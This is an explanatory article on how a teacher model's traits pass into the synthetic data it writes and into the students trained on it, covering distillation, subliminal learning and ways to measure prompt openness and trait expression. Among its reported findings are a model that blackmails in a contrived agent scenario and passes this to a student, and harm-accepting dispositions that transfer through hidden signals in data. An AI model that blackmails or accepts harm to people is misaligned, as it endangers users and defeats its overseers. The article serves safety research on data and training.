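# How open-ended prompts let a model's dispositions into the training data it generates

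## How a model's character can enter the data it writes

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns most of what it knows in pretraining, from a very large body of mostly human writing, and much of how it behaves in later training. Developers increasingly use synthetic data, which is text written by a language model, for that later training. The model that writes the data is the teacher, or generator, and the model that trains on it is the student. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation.

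Any teacher model has habits that nobody asked for. It may give the characters in its stories the same few names, apologise too readily, or treat obedience as a virtue. A developer who distils from it wants its algebra or its clear explanations, and would often prefer not to copy the rest. That seems easy with prompts that leave the teacher almost nothing to decide, but open-ended prompts leave it nearly every decision.

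### How developers make a synthetic corpus

Most of this data is used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. SFT adjusts the student model's parameters θ to raise log p_θ(y | x), the log-probability of the answer y given the prompt x. This is a sum over every token of the answer, so SFT trains the student on the name of a character in a story in the same way as on the result of a calculation.

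Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company generated training data for Beam, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. For its chat data, Reflection started with real user queries from a public collection called WildChat, filtered them heavily, and had a model play the user to produce conversations of 1 to 32 turns. It then removed answers that revealed hidden instructions, switched out of English, or guessed at facts the model could not have known. For questions about long documents, it sampled several answers per prompt from an open-weight model, scored them by matching them against a reference answer or having a judge model apply a rubric, and kept the best one if it passed a threshold. Open-ended, multi-turn chats make up 15% of the examples in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mixture and about a quarter of the tokens.

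The answers can come from a developer's own models or from another company's. Reflection AI often used older checkpoints (saved earlier versions) of its own model, particularly where an answer should reflect what the model itself knows. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open model family, reports replacing answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in its SFT data with answers from GPT-4.1. Cost is a large part of the appeal. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and accuses three Chinese laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude without permission. The practice extends beyond China. According to a LawAI commentary (2026), Elon Musk testified in court that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies."

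Much of a finished Gemini model's conduct apparently comes from SFT. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compares two pretrained Gemini models given only the SFT stage with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning (training by reward). The two sets scored similarly on a range of safety-related tests. Google DeepMind does not extend the finding to other model families, and Reflection AI found that reinforcement learning can dramatically change how often a behaviour occurs, although the SFT checkpoint gives a good first indication of it.

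### Dispositions, open prompts and neutral teachers

A disposition, or trait, is a stable tendency of a model, such as a preference, a mood, a value or a habit of style. No single answer reveals one. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats dispositions as something to infer from behaviour across many prompts and contexts. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) explains that the response format alone can make a model answer a questionnaire systematically, so a real trait has to show up again when the items, the framing and the task change. Some traits do seem to. In *EigenBench* (2025), which compares how well models' behaviour fits a set of values, researchers gave five models five different personas each. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores, but the underlying model still explained the other 21%.

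Prompt openness is the number of different answers that would be acceptable. "Convert 15 °C to Fahrenheit" has one right answer, 59 °F, while "Tell me a story about a teacher" has no obvious limit on acceptable answers. Human raters can give a rough estimate of openness. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), annotators judged whether a query allowed fewer than 3 reasonable answers, more than 20, or something in between. Openness describes the range of answers a prompt permits, not how much of that range a given model will use.

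Suppose a teacher model favors strictness and writes a story in which a stern schoolteacher turns out to be right about everything. The trait may have produced that character, or most models may write about schools that way. Researchers therefore compare the teacher's text with text from a neutral teacher. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) defines a neutral teacher as a matched model that follows the same procedure for generating data but skips the step that gave the other model its trait. The difference between the two bodies of text is the trait's expression.

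### Three steps from teacher to student

A trait reaches the student only if the teacher expresses it, the filter doesn't remove it, and the student learns it.

With the temperature prompt, the strict teacher and the neutral teacher both write "59 °F". If that is the whole answer, the trait hasn't entered the data, and no student could learn it from this example. The trait has far more ways to show in the story, where a schoolteacher punishes an idle pupil who returns years later to thank her. A filter for the word "discipline" would delete the story if it stated that discipline is everything, but would miss it if the plot made the same point without the word. A judge model might catch both versions, but it might also flag some harmless stories about strict schools.

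The student trains on whatever survives. It may come to favor strictness in general, or it may learn only that school stories contain a stern schoolteacher. It may also learn nothing, because it already wrote such stories. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need to test the student on different prompts, such as a parent's request for advice, and compare it with a second student trained on the neutral teacher's text. Habits learned on one kind of prompt can also appear on others. After Reflection AI trained a model on tool-use tasks that required it to ask a simulated user for missing details, the model began asking unnecessary follow-up questions in ordinary conversation.

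If the teacher answers the temperature prompt and adds a sentence explaining the conversion, its wording may differ slightly from the neutral teacher's. A filter that removes talk of discipline would leave that sentence in, so faint expressions of a trait can remain in the data even when strong ones are filtered out.

There is good evidence that models fill gaps in a prompt in consistent ways. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story about a person in a stated occupation, without specifying the person's gender. They made 75 separate requests for each of 106 occupations. Women led at least 80% of the stories in 35 occupations, and men did so in only 5. The median share of men across occupations was below 20% for every model, compared with 47% in US labour statistics.

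However, a student's training text can be a poor predictor of its behavior. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tracked the same habit across the training stages of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds that it made a worker of unspecified gender a woman were 2.3 times as high after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 3.1 times as high after the last stage. Yet the SFT data contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and its mentions of most of the 15 occupations skewed male. Part of the first increase may come from the test itself, since the pretrained model needed a differently phrased prompt. Even so, anyone who had counted gendered words in the SFT data would have predicted a much smaller change.

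Arthur Conmy's experiments in *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026) separate the second step from the third. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, tends to write distressed-sounding text when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Conmy had it answer 20,000 ordinary prompts, used a judge model to remove every example with any trace of negative emotion (about 1,000 of them), and trained a pretrained Qwen model on the rest. The student still scored higher for negative emotion than a control student whose teacher was a Llama model, though its outbursts were much milder than Gemma's. Conmy also tested a newer Gemma model that blackmails nearly every time in a contrived scenario where an AI agent finds compromising emails. A Qwen student trained on that model's answers almost never blackmailed (0–1%), while a Nemotron student trained on answers from the same teacher went from about 5% to 26%.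 Even a strong trait in the teacher may therefore transfer to one student and not to another.

### Visible content and hidden patterns

The story about the stern schoolteacher conveys its trait through its meaning. A reader could point to the passage that praises strictness, and a student model trained on that passage learns roughly what a human reader would. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, studied this route by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of real text and 0 to 50% text it had written itself. In most conditions, their prompts asked for biased biographies of people in six professions. The resulting models became better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's, and they raised their salary recommendations more for men than for women. One condition didn't ask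 for bias but did nothing to balance the genders. It produced the largest disparities of any condition in hiring recommendations, so the model's defaults had a larger effect there than the biases the researchers had requested.

A trait can also pass between models through statistical patterns that no reader would notice, such as a slight preference for one common word over another. The best-known case is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data whose meaning is unrelated to the trait. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) gives the example of a preference for owls.

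Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested for a similar effect using science and mathematics questions. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing, and had both answer thousands of questions. They used only questions that every version of the teacher could get right, and only correct answers to them. Then they trained smaller models on the answers and tested them in workplace scenarios. Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, avoided the harmful option 52% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 28% after learning from the harm-accepting one. Given the same preceding text, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2% of positions, often at ordinary words such as "rather" or "hold". When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from training, the gap shrank from 23 points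 to under 10. In a Qwen student, it shrank less, from 28 points to 20. With a second pair of teachers, built from a Mistral model, Granite showed little difference even before any positions were excluded, so the effect depends on the pairing of teacher and student.

The two routes are harder to tell apart in a corpus than in theory. When a filter removes every obvious instance of a trait and the student acquires it anyway, the cause might be a hidden pattern or scattered examples too mild for the filter to flag. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) lists both among seven hypotheses for what its researchers saw in Gemini. The distinction matters in practice because a better judge model could in principle find the mild examples, but no amount of careful reading will find a pattern that has no meaning.

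### Passive inheritance in "LLM See, LLM Do"

In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) call it "passive inheritance" when a student model's properties change after training on a teacher's text that nobody selected for those properties, and "active inheritance" when the text is selected for them on purpose. They used two teachers, LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and three students, the same two models and LLaMa2-13B, so in two of the six pairs a model learned from itself. The teachers answered the 52,000 prompts of Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions that the researchers considered neutral. Before and after training, the researchers measured the models' answers for length, readability, lexical diversity, social bias, toxicity and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

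Length changed most, more than doubling in some pairs. Lexical diversity changed by up to 16% and readability by around 8%. Overall social-bias scores changed by up to 36%, and toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six students. Training also affected how the models judged answers. After training on LLaMa2-7B's answers, Mixtral preferred answers from the LLaMa2 family 4.4 percentage points more often than before, although preferences depended more on the student than on the data. Models trained on their own answers changed less than models trained on another model's.

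"Inheritance" is a slightly misleading word for these results because students did not simply move towards their teachers. Some became less biased after learning from a more biased model, and LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral each wrote answers more than twice as long after training on the other's text, which is hard to explain by copying alone. The rise in toxicity may have little to do with the teachers, since earlier work had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. The design also has no neutral teacher. LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral differ in size, quality and much else, so the experiment shows that the source of the data matters but does not isolate the effect of any one trait. And because every run used the same pool of prompts, the experiment cannot show whether the open-ended ones had more influence.

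### The claim that openness governs leakage

Other things being equal, prompts that allow more acceptable answers may let more of the teacher's dispositions into the text and lead the student to take up more of them. A story, for example, requires dozens of choices that the prompt doesn't settle, and the teacher's dispositions probably settle them. Both parts of this hypothesis need testing, because more open prompts could bring more of the teacher's dispositions into the text without the student taking up more of them.

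Tang and Yen found that the trait got through even though their questions had right answers. But their teachers wrote out their reasoning step by step, and a correct derivation can be worded in many ways. The result therefore counts against judging openness by the final answer alone, but is still compatible with the idea that freedom in the whole text is what matters. Openness has to be measured before the test, because if every leak from a narrow prompt could be explained afterwards by leftover freedom in the wording, nothing could refute the claim.

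Open prompts may also do little to bring out differences between models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, answers from 42 models had an average similarity of 0.80 on highly open prompts, only slightly lower than the 0.84 on less open ones. If all models tell nearly the same story about a schoolteacher, the open prompt has done little to distinguish a strict teacher model from a neutral one.

A fair test would vary only the openness of the prompts and keep the teacher, the neutral teacher, the filter and the student fixed. It would match the amount of text, because a story contains far more tokens than a temperature. It would also control for subject, because a story about a schoolteacher is more likely to include views on discipline than a story about a thermometer. If the gap between the two students were no larger after open prompts than after narrow ones, the claim about uptake would be wrong.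 If the two teachers' texts also differed no more under open prompts than under narrow ones, the claim about expression would be wrong too.

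## Measuring how much freedom a prompt leaves

There are two main ways to score a prompt's openness. One is to have a model read the prompt and estimate how many answers would be acceptable. The other is to sample answers and measure how much they vary.

### Ratings from a judge model

A judge model can score how open-ended each prompt is, from 0 to 1. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) gives a 1 to prompts with many valid, diverse responses and a 0 to prompts with only a small set of reasonable ones. Scoring takes one short call per prompt and doesn't require generating any answers, so it is practical even for a very large pool.

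Some researchers only sort prompts into two groups. *Artificial Hivemind* used GPT-4o to judge whether real user queries had one valid answer or several, which yielded 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) also used GPT-4o to pick out prompts that should draw varied answers, and its choices matched human labels on 85 of the 100 prompts checked. A yes-or-no label is easy to check, but it puts "Name a primary color" in the same group as "Tell me a story".

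Finer scores are harder to check because people disagree about them. When three participants rated the same query for *Artificial Hivemind*, one sometimes chose "fewer than 3" reasonable answers while the other two chose "more than 20". Judge models also use rating scales differently. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had models grade mathematics solutions from 1 to 10. Qwen judges mostly gave scores near 10, while GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale. Rewording the GPT-OSS judges' instructions shifted their scores but left the ranking of solutions nearly unchanged. If openness ratings behave the same way, it is safer to compare the top and bottom fifths of one judge's ranking than to use a cut-off such as 0.7.

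The judge's instructions also need to define what counts as a different answer. *MemBubble* (2026) tells the judge to check whether several clearly different members of a category would be plausible answers, and rules out translation and summarization as not open enough. *Artificial Hivemind* lists as closed a request for an email that thanks Kathy for her quick reply and confirms that her invoice has arrived. The request is closed in content, but the writer still chooses nearly every word, so a model that apologizes too readily would have several chances to do so.

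Finally, the judge should get the same full input as the teacher, including any chat template (the standard markers that show a model where the user's message begins and ends). Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think about?*, gave models fragments such as "Let's think step by step." Without a chat template, the models wrote about a very wide range of topics. With one, they often asked what the user wanted to think through. A fragment that looks open-ended on its own can therefore be quite narrow in the format a developer uses.

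### Variation among sampled answers

Entropy measures how spread out a set of answers is. If answer i has frequency p_i, the entropy is H = −Σ p_i ln p_i. Suppose we ask a model ten times to name a Spanish-speaking country, and it answers Spain five times, Mexico three times and Peru twice. The entropy is 1.03 nats, and e^1.03 is about 2.8, so the answers are as varied as if the model had chosen evenly among 2.8 countries.

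Computing entropy over raw text would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this by sampling ten answers, grouping those that imply each other, and computing the entropy over the groups. One version of the method uses only the text, so it works on models whose probabilities aren't available. The grouping can still be too fine. In one case it separated answers giving the year a television service launched from answers giving the exact date, which made the model look uncertain when it wasn't.

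A simpler option is to count the groups. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on 1,000 pairs of answers that people had labeled as equivalent or not, then used it to count the distinct answers among ten samples. The classifier matched human labels on 79% of new pairs. A count is easier to interpret than an entropy, but it doesn't show how often each answer appears. Ten samples with nine identical answers and one different answer have a count of 2, as do ten samples split evenly between two answers.

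Both methods take much more work than getting a judge's rating. Ten 500-word stories for each of 100,000 prompts come to 500 million words, and someone then has to compare the stories in each set.

Ten samples are also too few for an open prompt. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that semantic entropy comes out too low at this sample size because some possible meanings never appear. One correction, which ecologists use to account for unseen species, multiplies the number of groups by n/(n − f), where n is the number of samples and f is the number of groups that appeared only once. With ten samples and six groups, four of them seen once, the estimate rises from 6 to 10. If all ten answers differ, the formula divides by zero, so McCabe and colleagues switch to a different estimator. Uncorrected entropy from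 ten samples cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats, whether a prompt has twenty possible answers or twenty thousand.

A low score may reflect the model more than the prompt. On the same set of prompts, Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 1.8 distinct answers per ten responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.9 from GPT-4o and 6.7 from the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. This is a serious problem for studying dispositions, because a strong disposition can itself lower the score. A teacher that put an owl at the center of every story would make "Tell me a story" look like a narrow prompt. Sampling from the neutral teacher, or from several unrelated models, would reduce this problem.

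High entropy can also mislead, because a model that doesn't know the answer may guess differently each time. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov et al., 2026) splits a model's uncertainty into three parts: doubt about what the user meant, randomness that would remain even if the meaning were clear, and the model's own ignorance. "Who won the race?", for example, is ambiguous but has a definite answer once the user says which race. On a set of ambiguous and unambiguous factual questions, a small Gemma model's total entropy was higher for an ambiguous question than for an unambiguous one only 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. The part that measures doubt about the user's meaning was higher 66% of the time. But that part doesn't measure openness either, since a request for a story stays open even when its meaning is clear.

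Stories are especially hard to group with these methods. Two stories almost never imply each other, so semantic entropy tends to put each in its own group. Zhang and colleagues instead treat two stories with the same plot but different character names as equivalent. That is reasonable for a reader who wants a fresh story, but it hides a teacher's habit of reusing the same few names.

Ranking prompts with a judge seems the most efficient choice for a first pass. Sampling is more useful for checking a few hundred prompts, especially those the judge ranks near the middle.

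### Freedom of content, wording, length, viewpoint and action

A single openness score combines several kinds of freedom. A translator has little say over content but a lot over wording. A request for a 200-word story in the first person fixes the length and point of view but leaves the plot open. An AI agent told to free up disk space might have a choice of permitted actions, such as deleting old logs, compressing them or asking the user first.

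These differences matter because a trait can only show where the prompt leaves the relevant choice open. A fondness for owls shows mostly when the model can choose the content, while a habit of flattery can show in the wording of a reply even when the facts are fixed. Caution may show most clearly in whether an agent asks before deleting logs. Sympathy for authority could affect whether a school story follows the teacher or the pupil. A developer worried about one trait would probably learn more from a score for the matching kind of freedom than from a score for overall openness.

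*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, sorting prompts into eight types and specifying what counts as a meaningful difference for each. "How many divisors does 196 have?" has one answer but allows different solution strategies, while a creative prompt allows differences in tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure. The researchers asked people whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different and compared automatic measures with the majority view. Judge models given the prompt type had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with that view, compared with 0.78 for a measure based on embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) and 0.63 for one based on shared vocabulary.

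On creative writing, however, the judges' advantage largely disappeared. Their correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, against 0.79 for embeddings, and people agreed with one another less than on any other type of prompt. These figures are rough, with only 15 pairs of answers per type, but the measures seem least reliable for the kind of prompt that the openness hypothesis is mostly about.

Prompts that are equally open can also push a model in different directions. *Templated or fully Synthetic?* (2026) compares political-opinion prompts made by inserting phrases into fixed templates with prompts written in full by a language model. The same model appeared to hold systematically different views depending on the method. With neutrally framed prompts, the templates exaggerated its leaning in the direction of the inserted phrase. Researchers comparing open and narrow prompts should therefore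 write both sets in the same way, or their results may reflect how the prompts were written instead of how open they are.

### Few meanings or few token sequences

"Constrained" can mean that an answer has little room to vary in meaning, or that the model has few tokens to choose from. A request for ten random numbers between 0 and 999 is constrained only in the first sense. There are 10^30 possible lists, but none is about discipline or owls. An answer of just "59 °F" is constrained in both senses.

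A judge could reasonably score the number list near 1 if asked how many answers are valid, and near 0 if asked how many different meanings an answer could have. The difference matters because students can pick up a teacher's preferences from such lists even though the numbers have no meaning, as van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) found in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

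*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures freedom at the level of tokens with the branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy per token. A model that always chose evenly among four next tokens would have a branching factor of 4. The paper estimates it from 50 samples per prompt, using the model's token probabilities, which some commercial providers don't release.

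The branching factor also depends heavily on the model. Models trained to follow instructions usually scored two to five times lower than their base models, and up to about ten times lower on prompts made of random characters. Yang and colleagues found that adding constraints to a prompt sometimes raised the branching factor, possibly because instructions about what not to write are hard to process. The rule in *MemBubble* that any added qualifier narrows the answer space is sound for the set of acceptable answers, but may not hold for the answers a model actually gives.

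### Expression as a divergence between two teachers

To put a number on a trait's expression for a prompt x, let p_T(y | x) be the probability that the teacher with the trait writes the answer y, and let p_N(y | x) be the same probability for the neutral teacher. Expression is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

D(x) = Σ_y p_T(y | x) ln [p_T(y | x) / p_N(y | x)]

The sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if each answer has the same probability under both teachers, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

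If both teachers must answer "59 °F", both give that answer probability 1, so the divergence is ln 1 = 0. Occasional mistakes barely change this. If one teacher is right 99% of the time and the other 98%, and all wrong answers are counted as a single outcome, the divergence is about 0.003 nats. This assumes that the trait doesn't affect the answer. A teacher with a preference for owls so strong that it mentions them in a temperature conversion would express its trait on any prompt.

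An open-ended prompt allows a trait to show in the answers but doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose n answers are possible and the neutral teacher is equally likely to give any of them. D(x) then equals ln n minus the entropy of the answers from the teacher with the trait, so it ranges from 0 to ln n. The maximum is 0 with one possible answer and about 3 nats with twenty. D(x) reaches the maximum only if the teacher with the trait gives the same answer every time, and it is 0 if that teacher also chooses evenly, however many answers are possible.

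The following invented example compares a neutral teacher with one that loves owls. For the two creative prompts, the comparison covers only whether an owl appears.

| Prompt | Neutral teacher | Owl-loving teacher | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me a story | Owl in 2% of stories | Owl in 20% of stories | 0.30 nats |
| Convert 15 °C to Fahrenheit | 59 °F | 59 °F | About 0 |
| Write me a song | Owl in 2% of songs | Owl in 2% of songs | 0 |

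The story prompt scores 0.2 ln(0.2/0.02) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.98) = 0.46 − 0.16, or about 0.30 nats per story. The song prompt may be just as open, but it scores 0 because the trait doesn't change how often owls appear in the songs.

The divergence of 0.30 is a lower bound on the divergence between the teachers' full stories. Sorting the stories into "owl" and "no owl" discards every other difference between the teachers, which can lower the divergence but never raise it. A divergence over the full text would also include differences unrelated to owls, such as added wordiness if the procedure that made the teacher favor owls also made it wordier.

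KL divergence does not show the direction of a change. If the neutral teacher put an owl in half its stories, a teacher that put one in 70% and a teacher that put one in 30% would both score 0.08 nats. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which uses the measure to compare models' answers to a questionnaire about morality, therefore also looks at the distribution of the answers. The score also depends on which teacher comes first in the formula. Swapping them in the story example gives 0.15 nats instead of 0.30.

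### Estimating the divergence from real text

Measuring a rare feature takes hundreds of samples. With only ten stories from each teacher, the neutral one would produce no owl stories about 82% of the time, and the formula would divide by zero if the owl-loving teacher wrote even one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* avoids this by adding one to every count. But if the owl-loving teacher wrote two owl stories in ten and the neutral teacher none, this correction would give 0.12 nats, less than half the true figure.

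Researchers with access to both teachers' token probabilities don't need to count. They can sample answers from the teacher with the trait, compute ln(p_T/p_N) for each, and take the average. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is correct on average but very noisy, and can even be negative, although the KL divergence never is. In the owl example, a story with an owl contributes 2.30 nats and a story without one contributes −0.20. A sample of five stories has a 33% chance of containing no owls, which would make the estimate −0.20.

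Amini and colleagues propose a steadier method. At each position in a sampled answer, it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, not just the sampled one, and adds up the results. They prove that its estimate is also correct on average and never noisier than the simple method's.

Because the total is a sum over tokens, long answers tend to score higher than short ones, and a developer can add up the scores across a whole corpus. Dividing by length makes stories and temperature conversions easier to compare, but it can hide a trait that shows in only a few places. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares how likely a Qwen model was to write each token of a text under prompts that induced a trait and under neutral prompts. When the trait was a preference for owls, five tokens per text accounted for 67% of the total absolute difference on average.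 If the difference were that concentrated in a story of several hundred tokens, the average per token could be close to zero.

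## Finding out what a generator writes when left free

Before generating a corpus, a developer can sample a few thousand of the teacher's answers to open prompts and record what recurs. This profile measures what the teacher expresses, not what a student model would learn from the corpus, but it shows which habits a filter will have to handle and whether a different teacher would avoid them.

### Near-unconstrained generation

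Kwon and Zou wrote 36 nearly empty prompts that name no topic, such as "Actually," and a lone punctuation mark. They had 16 open-weight models from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families continue these prompts without a chat template. Each model produced 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a top-p of 0.9, which excludes the least likely tokens, which together make up about a tenth of the probability at each step.

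Without a chat template, models sometimes repeat the same phrase over and over. Kwon and Zou counted text as degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters appeared at least five times in a row and the repeats made up at least 5% of the output. They found such repetition in 6.8% of the texts and kept only the part of those texts that came before it. They then used GPT-OSS-120B to label every text with a broad topic and a narrower one.

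The model families wrote about different things. Over half of GPT-OSS's texts were about programming (27.1%) or mathematics (24.6%), compared with about a fifth of DeepSeek's and Qwen's. Llama wrote the most literature (9.1%). DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of its texts, and GPT-OSS in fewer than 0.05%. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions. A simple classifier could identify which family wrote a text 80% of the time, and the exact model about half the time. When two other models also labeled the texts by topic, all three labelers agreed on only 63% of them, but the overall pattern held.

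The topics a model chooses don't by themselves show what it values, though. GPT-OSS hardly ever wrote about law, but Kwon and Zou point out that it isn't necessarily worse at legal tasks. Likewise, DeepSeek's religious texts don't show that it would favor religion in a story about a school. This method is probably most useful for finding habits that nobody would have thought to test for. For example, one of Llama's loops contained working links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts.

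It is also a poor guide to text generated in a chat format. When Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time using a chat template, the models mostly compared time to a river or a weaver. Without the template, they also compared it to mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows.

### Story preferences

A finished story reflects both what a model prefers and what it can write well. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate preference by having models choose constraints for a story instead of writing one. The researchers wrote 200 constraints, each one sentence long, with 50 each on events, style, characters and setting. In one constraint, a character overhears a conversation and realizes that a loved one has led a secret life. In the main version of the task, a model saw all 200 in random order and picked the 20 most useful for planning a single story.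 Six commercial models did this at least 160 times under each of three instructions: a plain one, one that stressed quality and one that stressed creativity.

The models picked style constraints 67% more often than event constraints, and this preference barely changed when the instruction did. They differed more over content. GPT-5 chose events that rearrange relationships 3.7 times as often as Claude Opus 4 did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose constraints about large-scale places about twice as often as Claude did. They also shared some content preferences. Together, the models chose urban settings 3.7 times as often as random picking would, and settings in an age of origins 0.17 times as often.

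*Narrative Landscape* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used the same task to measure how much each model repeats itself. If p_k is the share of a model's picks that went to constraint k, the effective number of constraints is 1/Σp_k². This number would be 200 if the model used every constraint equally often. Dividing 400 by this number gives the average number of constraints that two 20-item plans share, which would be 2 for a model picking at random.

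| Model | Effective number, plain instruction | Shared picks, plain | Shared picks, creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.8 | 9.3 | 8.1 |
| o4-mini | 55.3 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.2 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 64.2 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.9 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-Max | 130.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

GPT-5 had strong habits, while Qwen-Max was close to random. Asking for creativity made four of the six models more repetitive, including GPT-4.1, which became much more repetitive. Jung and colleagues conclude that switching models typically changed the output more than giving the same model a new instruction, but GPT-4.1 is a clear exception.

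These scores show that a model has habits but not what they are. When Jung and colleagues told GPT-5 to plan as a hopeful writer or as a cynical one, the scores were nearly the same even though the model picked very different constraints. The 2025 and 2026 papers also share their models, constraints and main task, so they don't confirm each other independently. Jung and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier paper that picking a constraint is only a proxy for writing.

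### Shared habits and distinctive ones

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of finished stories. They took 10,272 short stories from a 2020 collection of published books, had a Gemini model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five models. Another Gemini model then answered 304 questions about every human and AI story, such as whether it had subplots. People who checked a small sample mostly agreed with the model's answers.

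The five models' stories had much in common. Narrators commented openly on the theme in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones. AI stories were more likely to have no subplots (79% against 57%) and less likely to have a morally ambivalent protagonist (38% against 59%). Each model's stories also had some distinctive traits. Gossip drove the plot in 64% of GPT-5.4's stories, against 44–55% for the other sources, and 88% of Gemini 3 Flash's stories had bleak, oppressive settings.

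A classifier that used only narrative features picked the correct source of a story from the six possible sources 68% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. It most often confused Gemini with DeepSeek. Classifiers that used the raw text were right more than 99% of the time. A developer who switched from Gemini to DeepSeek might therefore get new wording but rather similar plots, and narrators would probably still explain the moral whichever of the five models the developer chose.

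Shorter answers also tend to be alike. *Artificial Hivemind* sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended queries. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models once wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures overstate the problem. The original paper compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, about 0.1. But two answers to the same prompt look alike even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for such pairs, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs of answers in the original paper exceeded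 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains.

They also counted the metaphors about time again. A river appeared in 90% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models and in 81% of 750 answers from 15 newer ones. The models share this habit very strongly, but people may have it too, and there is no good human sample for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

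The neutral-teacher method misses habits that both teachers share. If both compare time to a river in 90% of their answers, the measured expression is zero, although the student will still see that comparison many times. Changing the teacher won't help much either, but changing the prompt might. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the number of answers the labeling model couldn't classify roughly doubled.

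Some sameness is specific to a single model and prompt. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites a study by Rettberg and Wigers of 11,800 stories that one model wrote from one prompt, varied by country. Most had the same plot, in which someone in a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. A developer who had only these results couldn't tell whether the plot came from the model, came from the prompt or was common in AI fiction generally.

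### Open and closed tests of political stance

Most tests of a model's politics are closed, meaning the model picks an answer from a list. They are easy to score, and if their results matched what the model writes freely, a developer could skip reading its essays.

In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) collected 156,240 answers from six open-weight models to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire. Some instructions listed four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and others let the model answer freely. Another model sorted the free answers into the same categories. Llama 3 tended to agree with the propositions when it had to choose an option. When it wrote freely, it disagreed more, and it refused or stayed neutral more often. The gap was wider when the prompt told it to answer as someone on the far right.

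Wright and colleagues also grouped similar sentences in the free answers and found 584 recurring arguments, most of them used by at least two models. Many appeared with both left-wing and right-wing personas in the prompt. A student model trains on these arguments as well as the verdicts, so a test that records only verdicts misses part of what enters the data.

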